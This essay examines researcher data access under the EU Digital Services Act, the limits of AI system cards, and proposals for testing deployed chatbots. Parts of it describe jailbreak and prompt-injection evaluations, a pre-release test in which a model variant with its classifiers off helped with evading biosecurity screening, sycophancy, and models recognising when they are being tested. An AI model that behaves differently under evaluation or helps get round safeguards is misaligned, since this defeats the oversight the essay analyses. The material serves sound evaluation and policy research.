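The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the act sets out two kinds of access.

Under Article 40(12), a service must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, use data that is already publicly accessible on its interface. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data that is not public if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against them. The risks include those to minors, mental well-being and elections. A national regulator, not the company, vets the researchers, but the company can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

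Applicants must explain why they cannot do the project with data from other sources. *The Great Data Standoff* points out that they also need to know what data a company holds before they can ask for it. For social media, researchers can work some of this out from privacy policies and the data users download. This would be harder for a chatbot's filter records, which users never see.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, so as of early December researchers cannot yet use Article 40 of the Act to demand ChatGPT's data. The Commission designated no other chatbot in that decision.

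It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. The decision does not appear to separate search from chat, though the Commission did separate Snapchat's functions, designating it for its social network and not for its private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

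If regulators accept that argument, a vetted researcher could ask how often ChatGPT shows a crisis notice to people who mention suicide. Otherwise, the researcher might get data only on conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web.

Researchers' right to public data may be less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. It is unclear whether an answer written for one account counts as publicly accessible. Some platforms meet their duty to provide public data by letting researchers collect it automatically, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

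Article 40 already covers AI-written answers in one designated search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

### What Meta and TikTok supply

Experience with social media suggests that a legal right to data does not guarantee that researchers get all of it. The Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access, and has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of Article 40(12).

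To test the data that Meta and TikTok give researchers, Bekavac and Mayer set up one artificial account on Instagram during the 2024 US presidential election and another on TikTok during the 2025 German election. Both accounts interacted mainly with political posts. Software recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts' recommendation feeds, more than 4,000 posts in all. The researchers then looked for the same posts through Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces.

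The researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure reflects an earlier rule that gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The old rule excluded 49.35% of the posts in the sample and the current one excludes 2.47%, although other restrictions may still exclude more.

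TikTok's missing quarter probably has a different cause. Only 77% of the posts were still online when the researchers checked TikTok on 4 March 2025, so users or the platform had probably removed most of what the research interface could not find. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others, so a researcher who studied only the surviving posts would underestimate how much political material users had seen. OpenAI's exclusion of deleted chats and banned accounts could distort a study of harm in a similar way.

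Much of the information attached to each post was missing too. For one Instagram post, Meta sent 236 data fields to the user's browser but only 100 to the research interface. An earlier study of TikTok found 186 fields in the browser and 32 in the research interface. Many of the missing fields probably have no research value, but some, judging by their names, record warnings, fact-checks or reduced distribution. Researchers need those fields to see whether the platform acted on a harmful post. Chatbot logs would have the same weakness if they didn't include a record of filters and routing.

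The comparison used only one account per platform, so the percentages may not apply to other users or subjects. But it shows that researchers can audit a company's data if they have an independent record of what users saw.

### Privacy

Companies have a good reason not to release conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and about other people who never agreed to have their information shared. Removing names may not be enough, since a message that mentions a small town, an unusual job and a recent divorce can identify its author.

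Privacy safeguards can also hide rare harms. When Chatterji and colleagues linked ChatGPT use to people's occupations, their data partner withheld results for any group of fewer than 100 users. If OpenAI applied that rule to weekly counts of harm, a failure that affected one in 10 million users would go unreported, because it would affect only 90 of 900 million users.

Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can confidently tell whether a particular person was counted. Noise of plus or minus about 14 users would hardly affect a count of 27,000, but it would make a count of 10 useless. Strauss and colleagues propose releasing logs protected this way and giving accredited auditors and regulators deeper access.

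Privacy is a strong reason to withhold users' conversations but not overall failure rates. OpenAI could publish how often ChatGPT responds badly to suicidal users without revealing anything about individual users. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies also fear lawsuits and competitors, since detailed logs can contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation.

### Access and independence

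Researchers who do get company records may become less independent of the company. Lin and colleagues pointed out in September 2026 that the developer or operator often has the most complete information about how people use a system and how it fails. An evaluator needs that information for a meaningful result, but the organisation supplying it may have a stake in the result.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a study of Waymo's self-driving cars, which compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison was possible because Waymo knew how far its cars had driven, a figure missing from public crash reports. But Waymo was involved in this study of its own safety. Lin and colleagues do not regard such work as invalid, but they ask researchers to disclose how they got the data, how they defined the outcomes and what they assumed. They also want independent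 replication where possible. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much company involvement changes results.

Six of the seven people who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* were affiliated with OpenAI, two of them also with Harvard and one also with Duke. They had access to records that no outside team could obtain, so no outside team can repeat their analysis.

Outside researchers may also have to work under the company's supervision. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that TikTok can monitor everything non-academic researchers do in the computing environment it provides, and that its employees check the results of larger queries before releasing them. Bekavac and Mayer report that some platforms require researchers to submit drafts before publication.

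When a regulator chooses the researchers, as under Article 40(4), the company has less influence, but it still extracts the data. Researchers could check for omissions by holding conversations from their own accounts, keeping copies, and asking the company for its records of them. This would reveal missing messages or filter decisions in those conversations, but not whether the company had counted harm sensibly across other users' conversations.

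## What model cards and system cards test

Developers could answer many of these questions, because they run the product and hold the records of its use. They publish most of their test results in the model card or system card that accompanies a release. Some tests in recent cards closely resemble real use. But many of the main safety scores come from tests run with parts of the product switched off, and readers have to read each test's description to find out which parts.

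### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to publish a short document with every trained model, giving its intended uses, the data behind it and its accuracy for different groups of people. Their two examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. The smile detector wrongly reported smiles on older men more often than on other people. Both programs did little beyond running the model, so a buyer could learn most of what they needed to know by testing the model.

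A chatbot depends on much more than its model, and developers began to use a broader term, "system card". In 2022 Meta published one on how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in 2023, often discussed the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. But the term did not specify how much of the product a developer would test.

### Test conditions in the GPT-6 Astra card

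Test conditions can differ a great deal within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, includes the following safety tests.

| Test | What the model faces | Product safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Difficult conversations modelled on real traffic | Off |
| Self-harm and violence | Conversations in which the danger emerges over several messages | Also tested with one safeguard, "safety context", switched on |
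| Users under 18 | Difficult examples drawn from real use | Under-18 protections on |
| Agent tasks | Requests that involve taking actions, some through plugins | Not stated |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Prompts that other models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models | Off |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | An attacker that adapts to each answer | Off |
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions from the user or in outside content | Not stated |

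In describing these tests, OpenAI does not state which checkpoint answered, whether it had ChatGPT's own system prompt or a user's stored memory, or whether a router could pass a message to another model. It does say that it ran the Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards, and it warns that the jailbreak tests measure only one layer of its defences. In the product, classifiers and other safeguards make a successful jailbreak much harder.

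The jailbreak tests are demanding in other ways. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra could not do well simply by having practised against that attacker. In the multi-turn test, Astra passes only if it withstands every one of *n* attempts. If it resists each attempt with probability *d*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

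*D* = *d*<sup>*n*</sup>

The same formula shows why a small change in a high score can matter. Resistance to prompt injections in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. An agent that met 100 such attacks would have about a 2% chance of resisting them all at the lower rate and about an 81% chance at the higher one. This calculation assumes the attacks are independent, which is unlikely in practice, since a wording that works once may work again.

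### Tests closer to real use

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks with its ChatGPT agent in 2025 because recent models scored almost perfectly on its older tests. It has used them in later system cards, including the one for GPT-5.5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the conversations in the benchmarks cover several languages and run over multiple turns.

On the harder set, GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and one category of sexual content, a difference the older set could not detect. OpenAI's staff read the sexual answers and judged them low-severity violations of its policy. A developer that wanted to publish only flattering results could have kept using the older set.

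Like OpenAI's test of conversations about suicide, the Production Benchmarks consist of deliberately hard cases, so their results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. They also leave out the effects of the filters, system prompt and memory.

The tests with safety context more closely resemble the deployed product. This safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, so it may treat a seemingly harmless message differently if the user sent an alarming one the day before. Because OpenAI ran the same prompts with and without the safeguard, the comparison can isolate its effect. An academic evaluator with a new account would have trouble reproducing the comparison because the account would have no earlier conversations for the safeguard to use.

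Astra's under-18 tests also leave protections on. OpenAI trained the model itself to apply stricter limits when it has information that the user is a teenager, and the surrounding system adds restrictions on sensitive content. The scores therefore describe what happens once ChatGPT treats someone as under 18. If it recognises a share *a* of teenage users, the failure rate for all teenagers is

*r* = *a r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)*r*<sub>0</sub>

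where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the failure rate with the protections and *r*<sub>0</sub> the rate without them. Suppose these are 5% and 20%, and ChatGPT recognises 80% of teenagers. The overall rate is then 8%, and half of the failures fall on the fifth of teenagers whom the system took for adults. A test with the protections already on cannot measure *a*.

Some cards report tests with simulated users, which can respond to what the model has just written, whereas a fixed script sends the same messages however the model answers. OpenAI used simulated users in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on mental health conversations with adversarial simulated users. Simulated users may not behave like people in distress, a drawback that Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged in their study of delusions. The Astra card also has a section on false statements in cases that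 real users had flagged.

For Astra, OpenAI also ran a simulation that replayed more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given Codex, its programming tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were real but came from employees of an AI company, who may give an agent different work and permissions than a small business or a student would.

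The GPT-5 card even includes a measurement from live use. OpenAI first tested sycophancy offline by sending each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and scoring the answers. The sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a fall of 64%. OpenAI then compared the two models in early trials with customers and estimated that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. In this case the offline test gave a good estimate of the improvement in the product.

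The live estimate, like OpenAI's 65% reduction for conversations about self-harm and suicide, does not show how many bad answers remained. It also covered only gpt-5-main, while some ChatGPT users would get answers from other GPT-5 models. Still, OpenAI randomly sampled answers from customers' actual conversations, with whatever instructions and settings those customers had, and no test of an isolated model can reproduce those conditions.

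### Earlier checkpoints and untested settings

A card can describe a version of the model that the company never releases. OpenAI's card for o1, published in December 2024, listed two checkpoints. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content on the version it released on 5 December. Outside red-teamers used a near-final checkpoint, as did OpenAI in its own tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI considered the earlier results applicable to the released version because both checkpoints shared a base model and the later training had made only small improvements in following instructions and formats.

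That reasoning is stronger for some results than for others. A little extra training on formats is unlikely to teach a model much new biology. It could more easily change whether the model complies with a cleverly worded request, which is what red-teamers test. The card at least listed which checkpoint each test used, so readers could judge this for themselves.

In other cases, the tested and deployed models share a checkpoint but run in different settings. ChatGPT offered gpt-5-thinking-pro, which ran gpt-5-thinking with additional parallel computation. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests in this setting because it had determined that the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies".

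The two versions share their weights, so it is plausible that they refuse similar requests. Capability is another matter. If a model solves a task on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 8, this is 83%. That is an upper bound, because a real system must also recognise the successful attempt and its attempts are not fully independent. But it shows why a developer shouldn't assume that extra parallel computation leaves dangerous capabilities unchanged.

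OpenAI later made an exception for such cases. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the *GPT-5.5 system card*, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5 results as proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where the parallel setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

### Models tested separately behind a router

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models with a router that chose between them. The GPT-5 system card reports separate jailbreak scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but none for ChatGPT with the router in use. On requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%.

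If the router sends a share *w* of these requests to gpt-5-main, and its choice has nothing to do with how dangerous each request is, the product's failure rate in percentage terms is

*F* = 6.6*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

At *w* = 0.8 the rate is 5.4%, and at *w* = 0.2 it is 1.7%. But the router chooses a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and phrases such as "think hard about this", rather than at random. It might therefore send a long, elaborate jailbreak to the more resistant model, or a short one to the weaker model. Once customers reach their usage limits, smaller versions of both models take over, which adds two more scores to the mixture.

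OpenAI also trained the router continuously on signals from real use, including which answers people preferred and when they switched models. The share of requests each model handled could therefore change every week, while the scores in the card stayed accurate for each model. Estimating the product's failure rate would require OpenAI to run the test through the router or publish how the router distributed similar requests.

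According to Astra's card, the model can also decline a broader range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, when those requests have both harmless and harmful uses. The same model may therefore refuse one person's question about a laboratory method and answer another's, even with no router involved, so a single refusal rate can't describe its behavior toward both.

### Changes after publication

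OpenAI now documents its updates much more fully than it did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The table lists what OpenAI published or changed in the 75 days between the GPT-6 Astra card and the next major card.

| Date in 2026 | Publication or change |
|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra card |
| 9 September | Clarification of how the alignment tests relate to training, with more on their limits |
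| 22 September | Corrected health scores; GPT-6 Sol and Luna added |
| 29 September | Appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |
| 7 October | Separate card for an update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 26 October | Addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | Addendum for another update to GPT-6 Luna |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 card |

The October documents repeat many kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks, mental health, users under 18 and cases that users flagged. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the same topics for GPT-6.1 Terra. The later Luna update appears in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's cards and addenda.

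This is an improvement, but someone who tested "GPT-6 Luna" in October still has to work out from the test dates which of three versions they used. The documents are also tied to model releases, and ChatGPT's system prompt or memory can change between releases.

The correction on 22 September was to HealthBench, which tests answers in medical conversations. OpenAI had run Astra with the wrong configuration, so the published scores were wrong for 19 days. Such errors will happen in documents this long, and OpenAI kept a public record of the change.

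Scores for older models also change between cards. When OpenAI compares a new model with a previous one, the older model's score may come from a later version of that model than the one tested for its launch card. OpenAI also changes its test questions and graders, and warns readers not to compare scores across cards. A trend in jailbreak scores across successive cards may therefore reflect changes in the test rather than in the models.

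Two days after publishing the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected two errors about which configuration had produced a score. It changed the label "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and changed the reasoning effort at which Fable had done best on one test from maximum to high. The errors would have been easy to miss because Fable and Mythos share the same weights and differ in their safeguards.

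Anthropic made the same revision after it replaced the hidden limit on AI development. The change log in *Claude Fable 5* records that the company removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguards, because it was no longer relevant. The removal makes sense for customers, but a researcher who had tested Fable on its first day would need the footnote, since it described the product they had used.

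Google may change its cards without leaving a similar record. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that the company may update a card, for example with new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". The company's public index gives one date for each card, labelled as the latest update. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, although Google had published a card for the preview version in April.

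### Cards that arrive late

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, calling the model experimental. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), dated 9 April, described this as an apparent breach of Google's public promises. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed to commitments Google made to the Biden administration in 2023 and under the G7's code of conduct for AI. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Its spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

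Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 12 weeks after the release.

People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google called it experimental, and a bad answer does the same harm whatever the label. Google's distinction between experimental and finished models does have some logic, because a company may revise an early version before it has completed its tests. But the distinction can leave a model undocumented. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model.

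As of 23 November 2026, the index had a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October, but none for Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon. Google had opened Carbon to selected users on 28 October and released Neon on 18 November. Neon had therefore been out for only five days, a much shorter delay than the one in 2025. The index may also lag behind the documents it lists.

Even a model card that Google publishes on time may not fully describe the testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* explains that the cards summarise results given in full in separate safety reports. One such report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers severe risks from weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card of the model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, for the approach to evaluation and known limitations.

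### Models that recognise a test

A developer could test the right checkpoint in the right setting and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. On 9 September, OpenAI changed the Astra card to name evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

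In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next card and noted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time and thinks it safe to assume that, unless OpenAI corrects course, future Astra models will always know when someone is testing them.

Even then, a model might recognise a test and still behave the same way, so more frequent signs of recognition do not show how much recognition changed the scores. But the finding gives developers another reason to test with conversations that resemble real traffic, and to compare the results with records from the product after release.

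### Why developers test without the product

Developers usually offer one model in several products. OpenAI offers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), which makes six combinations of model and product. If memory, web search and one further safeguard can each be on or off, there are up to 48. Testing every combination on the 7,290 prompts from Wang and colleagues' study would require about 350,000 answers, not counting repeats for new system prompts. Developers who build on the API also write their own instructions, which OpenAI can't test in advance. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured false statements both with and without web browsing, because browsing is on by default in ChatGPT but many API requests don't use it.

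This is a good reason not to test every combination, but a weaker one for leaving out the default version of ChatGPT, which has far more users than most of the others.

Developers also want to know what lies behind the filters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company tests without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *m* of a set of dangerous requests, and that the filters stop a fraction *f* of those answers. The fraction that reaches the user is

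*h* = *m*(1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.99, a product whose model fails on 90% of the requests lets through 0.9% of them, and one whose model fails on 2% lets through 0.02%. In a test of 20 requests through the product, both would probably show no failures. But if an attacker got around the filter, the first model would fail 45 times as often as the second.

*f* also has to be measured on the requests that get past the model. A filter may stop 99% of harmful answers to ordinary requests but only half of those to disguised requests, which are the most likely to get past the model. Multiplying an average filter score by an average model score can therefore make the deployed system look much safer than it is.

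*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), for example, describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's model that shared a checkpoint but had different safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, asked them for help evading biosecurity screening. With the production safeguards on, the model refused every time. But an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra in the same condition.

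A test of the product alone would have missed this. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task even without the classifiers. Naming a checkpoint therefore doesn't fully identify what was tested, since variants with the same checkpoint could behave so differently.

Time is the third constraint. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and finished its report a week later, on 13 November. The model was released on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access. Other parts of a product may still be changing during such a week of testing, so results for a complete version could be out of date by launch.

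A short schedule explains gaps in a card on release day better than gaps that remain two months later. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the categories in its Production Benchmarks after launch to see how the model performs online. It also has a way to revise cards, so it could publish some of those later measurements in the change log without delaying a launch.

### Outside checks of what cards report

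SecureBio could check OpenAI's safeguards because OpenAI had given it the variants. Reviewers without that access mostly have to work from the published documents.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, examines how developers test for dangerous capabilities and how much they explain, including whether a company described the tools it gave the model, compared the results with human performance or used a version trained to comply with every request. In at least one case, it notes that the final rounds of safety tests used the same model version as the release, which suggests that reviewers cannot take this for granted.

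McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, in 2025. Developers who follow it publish what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. The Evaluation Cards project is much broader and covers 101,843 results on 5,816 models, or about 18 per model. Projects like these make omissions easier to see, but they can't fill in test conditions that a developer never published.

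Readers like Mowshowitz offer less formal commentary. The GPT-6.2 card says that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing declines in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz highlighted this and credited OpenAI for reporting it plainly, but read the adjustment as only partly reversing the decline. Such commentary reaches people who don't read the card, but it relies on the same text and can't establish how the released product behaves.

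### Which claims a model test can support

Testing a model outside the deployed product is the right way to assess what it could do in the wrong hands. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that its results, obtained with cyber safeguards off, do not reflect performance in public deployment. The results are evidence about the models' abilities and the damage that could follow if someone stole the weights or broke the filters, but they are not evidence that a ChatGPT subscriber can attack a company's network.

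The division between Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which continues in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), illustrates the distinction. The 5.2 card includes a METR report on Mythos's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos is better for measuring capability because Fable's safeguards could hide it. But most customers use Fable, so claims about their experience require testing Fable.

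| Claim | Test that could support it |
|---|---|
| The model can find unknown software flaws | The model with good tools and no filters |
| New training made the model refuse more dangerous requests | Old and new models under the same conditions, without filters |
| The filters block most attempts to get such help | The same requests with and without the filters |
| ChatGPT shows a crisis notice to suicidal users | The complete product, including its display |
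| The app became less sycophantic last month | The product before and after, or records of real conversations |
| Fewer than one user in 10,000 receives dangerous advice | A representative sample of real use |

Customers can encounter a higher failure rate than the one measured by testing a model without safeguards. Safeguards remove some bad answers, but the system prompt, memory and a long conversation can also make the model's own answers worse. If the model's own failure rate rises from *m* to *m*′ inside the product, and safeguards remove a fraction *f* of the failures, the rate that users see is *m*′(1 − *f*). For example, if *m* = 2%, *m*′ = 6% and *f* = 0.5, users see a failure rate of 3%, compared with 2% in the test without safeguards.

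There may be no filter for sycophancy, in which case *f* is close to zero and any increase in sycophancy reaches the user in full. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku sided with both versions of a dispute about twice as often in the chatbot as through the API. A model card based only on tests of the model itself would have understated the problem for the chatbot's users, even if all its numbers were correct.

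## Proposals for letting outsiders test deployed systems

To check a claim about ChatGPT itself, a researcher needs permission to send questions automatically, a way to tell which version answered, and some idea of what information the product has about the user. Companies could supply all of this by changing the product or its API. They could also appoint outside evaluators and give them access to internal systems, which Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging in September 2026. Those evaluators mostly study severe risks and models in training, and the arrangements give university researchers no new access.

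### An endpoint that reproduces the app

An endpoint is an address that programs send requests to. A product-equivalent endpoint would pass each request through the same router, hidden instructions, tools and filters as the app, and return everything a customer would see, including any crisis notice. Gorijavolu and colleagues propose something similar for health chatbots. They want companies to let independent teams test "browser-equivalent workflows at scale", with privacy safeguards, rate limits, audit logs and rules for disclosing problems.

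With such an endpoint, researchers would not have to type prompts by hand or break the terms of service. If it also accepted invented customer profiles, each with a subscription plan, location and stored memories, they could study personalisation without opening accounts in false names.

OpenAI's API name "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, but it leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and router, and OpenAI can change the model without notice. An endpoint that matched the product would need to reproduce the model and all these other layers, and report which version of each was used for a response. The company would also have to keep old versions running for a while so that researchers could repeat a study.

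Outsiders would still have to check that the endpoint matched the app, because a company could leave out a layer by mistake or on purpose. They could type a small sample of the same questions into the app and compare the answers. If the answers differ visibly on 5% of questions, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one difference. This works for differences that chance rarely produces, such as a missing crisis notice. A small difference in accuracy would take far more questions to detect.

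The research programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not include such an endpoint. One could serve academics as well as appointed evaluators, and it would be the most direct way to study a consumer product at scale. It would not show which layer caused a failure or how often real customers encounter that failure.

### Version labels and change logs

A version label on every answer would let researchers tell whether two studies had tested the same system. Companies might object that a precise version name gives away secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, accept that it could disclose details of a model's architecture or late changes to its training. They suggest using an arbitrary identifier that is unique to each version and reveals nothing else about it.

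They also argue for showing the identifier to the public. A model that sells well may do badly in a safety test, so a company has an incentive to give evaluators one version and customers another. If the evaluator's report and the customer's screen both showed the identifier, anyone could check whether the two matched.

A dishonest company could still put the same label on two versions. Companies could make this harder by computing the label with a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. An auditor with access to the weights, system prompt and filter settings could then check the label by recomputing the code, but everyone else would have to rely on that auditor.

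Some companies already publish partial records of their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and phone apps since August 2024 and has promised to log its changes to them. By November 2025 the log listed three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The published prompts omitted the descriptions of some tools available to the model. The institute found no comparable disclosure from OpenAI or Google for their leading systems.

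Anthropic's log is open to academics and concerns a consumer product, but it covers only one layer of that product. Gorijavolu and colleagues want change logs for the model, the safety measures and the personalisation wherever these affect health advice. Keeping such logs would probably take little extra work, since a company has to track its own versions anyway. Attackers might be able to learn from a detailed log of filter changes when a safeguard had become weaker, but they could not learn this from a bare version label.

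### Disclosure of user signals

Gorijavolu and colleagues could not tell which of seven possible signals, such as location, memory and subscription, influenced a chatbot's answers. Privacy policies may describe what data a company collects, but they rarely explain how the data affect an answer. The researchers ask companies to disclose which categories of signal can influence health answers, but not the algorithms that use them.

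Even if each of the seven signals had only two settings, there would be 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 kinds of account. At 100 questions for each kind, a full test would take 12,800 prompts. If the company disclosed that only location and memory mattered, the researchers would need four kinds of account and 400 prompts.

The disclosure would not show how strongly a signal affected the answers or in which direction. Gorijavolu and colleagues are particularly concerned about signals that correlate with race, income or language. A chatbot might require more alarming symptoms from some patients than from others before advising them to see a doctor. It could do this without ever stating a false fact, in which case an accuracy test would miss the problem.

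A company's list could also be honest but incomplete, because the company may not know everything its model responds to. Harvey and colleagues found that Amazon's shopping assistant served people worse when they wrote in some dialects. Such an effect can arise without any engineer designing it, so researchers would still have to vary the wording of their questions.

So far, companies disclose such signals piecemeal, for example in Anthropic's release notes about memory and health. A fuller list would take little effort and would help anyone testing the consumer product. Companies have reason to keep some signals secret, such as those OpenAI uses to identify high-risk accounts, because users could try to avoid triggering them.

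### Access to the middle layers

Neumann and Singh (2025), in *Caught in the Cascade*, count hidden reasoning, memory, knowledge bases, tools and safety guidelines among the middle layers. A company could open these layers by giving researchers a trace, a record of what happened to one request. It would contain the router's choice, the full text the model received, the model's raw answer, any decision by a filter and the text on the screen. With traces, Ramaswamy and colleagues could probably have found out whether ChatGPT Health's crisis notice vanished because a classifier missed the danger or because the interface failed to display it.

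A trace records what happened but not what would have happened without a given layer. To find that out, researchers need to switch layers on and off. A router, memory and one filter have eight on-off combinations, so running 100 prompts ten times in each would produce 8,000 answers. Comparing them could show, for example, that the filter works well for new users but fails when the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

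Security is a more serious objection here than to version labels. Bucknall and colleagues point out that details of safeguards can help people get around those safeguards and may be commercially valuable. A company could reduce the risk by reporting only that a safety filter had changed an answer, without disclosing the filter's rule or threshold. This would usually be enough to find where a failure occurred, but not to fix it.

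Companies have opened small parts of these layers to outsiders. Anthropic notifies users of its app when a question passes from Claude Fable to Claude Opus, so academics who use the app can see that routing decision. OpenAI gave SecureBio variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards, but SecureBio was an appointed evaluator and studied biological risks rather than ordinary use of ChatGPT.

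### Privacy for both sides

The company is not the only party with something to hide. If an evaluator's questions leak, the company may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test becomes useless. Suppose that a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly, but has learned the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score is then

0.70 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.76

The six extra points exceed the average difference between the API and the chatbots in the study by Wang and colleagues.

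Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let *P<sub>M</sub>* be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R<sub>E</sub>* what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let *P<sub>E</sub>* be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R<sub>M</sub>* what the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

*P<sub>M</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>E</sub>* ≠ ∅ and *P<sub>E</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>M</sub>* ≠ ∅

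The evaluator needs to know the exact model version, which the owner wants to hide. The owner wants to read the prompts to check for misuse, but that would expose the test. The evaluator may also want to hide the scoring method, because a developer that knows it can build a model to satisfy it. This conflict over secrecy has already limited one well-known test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. Its organisers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

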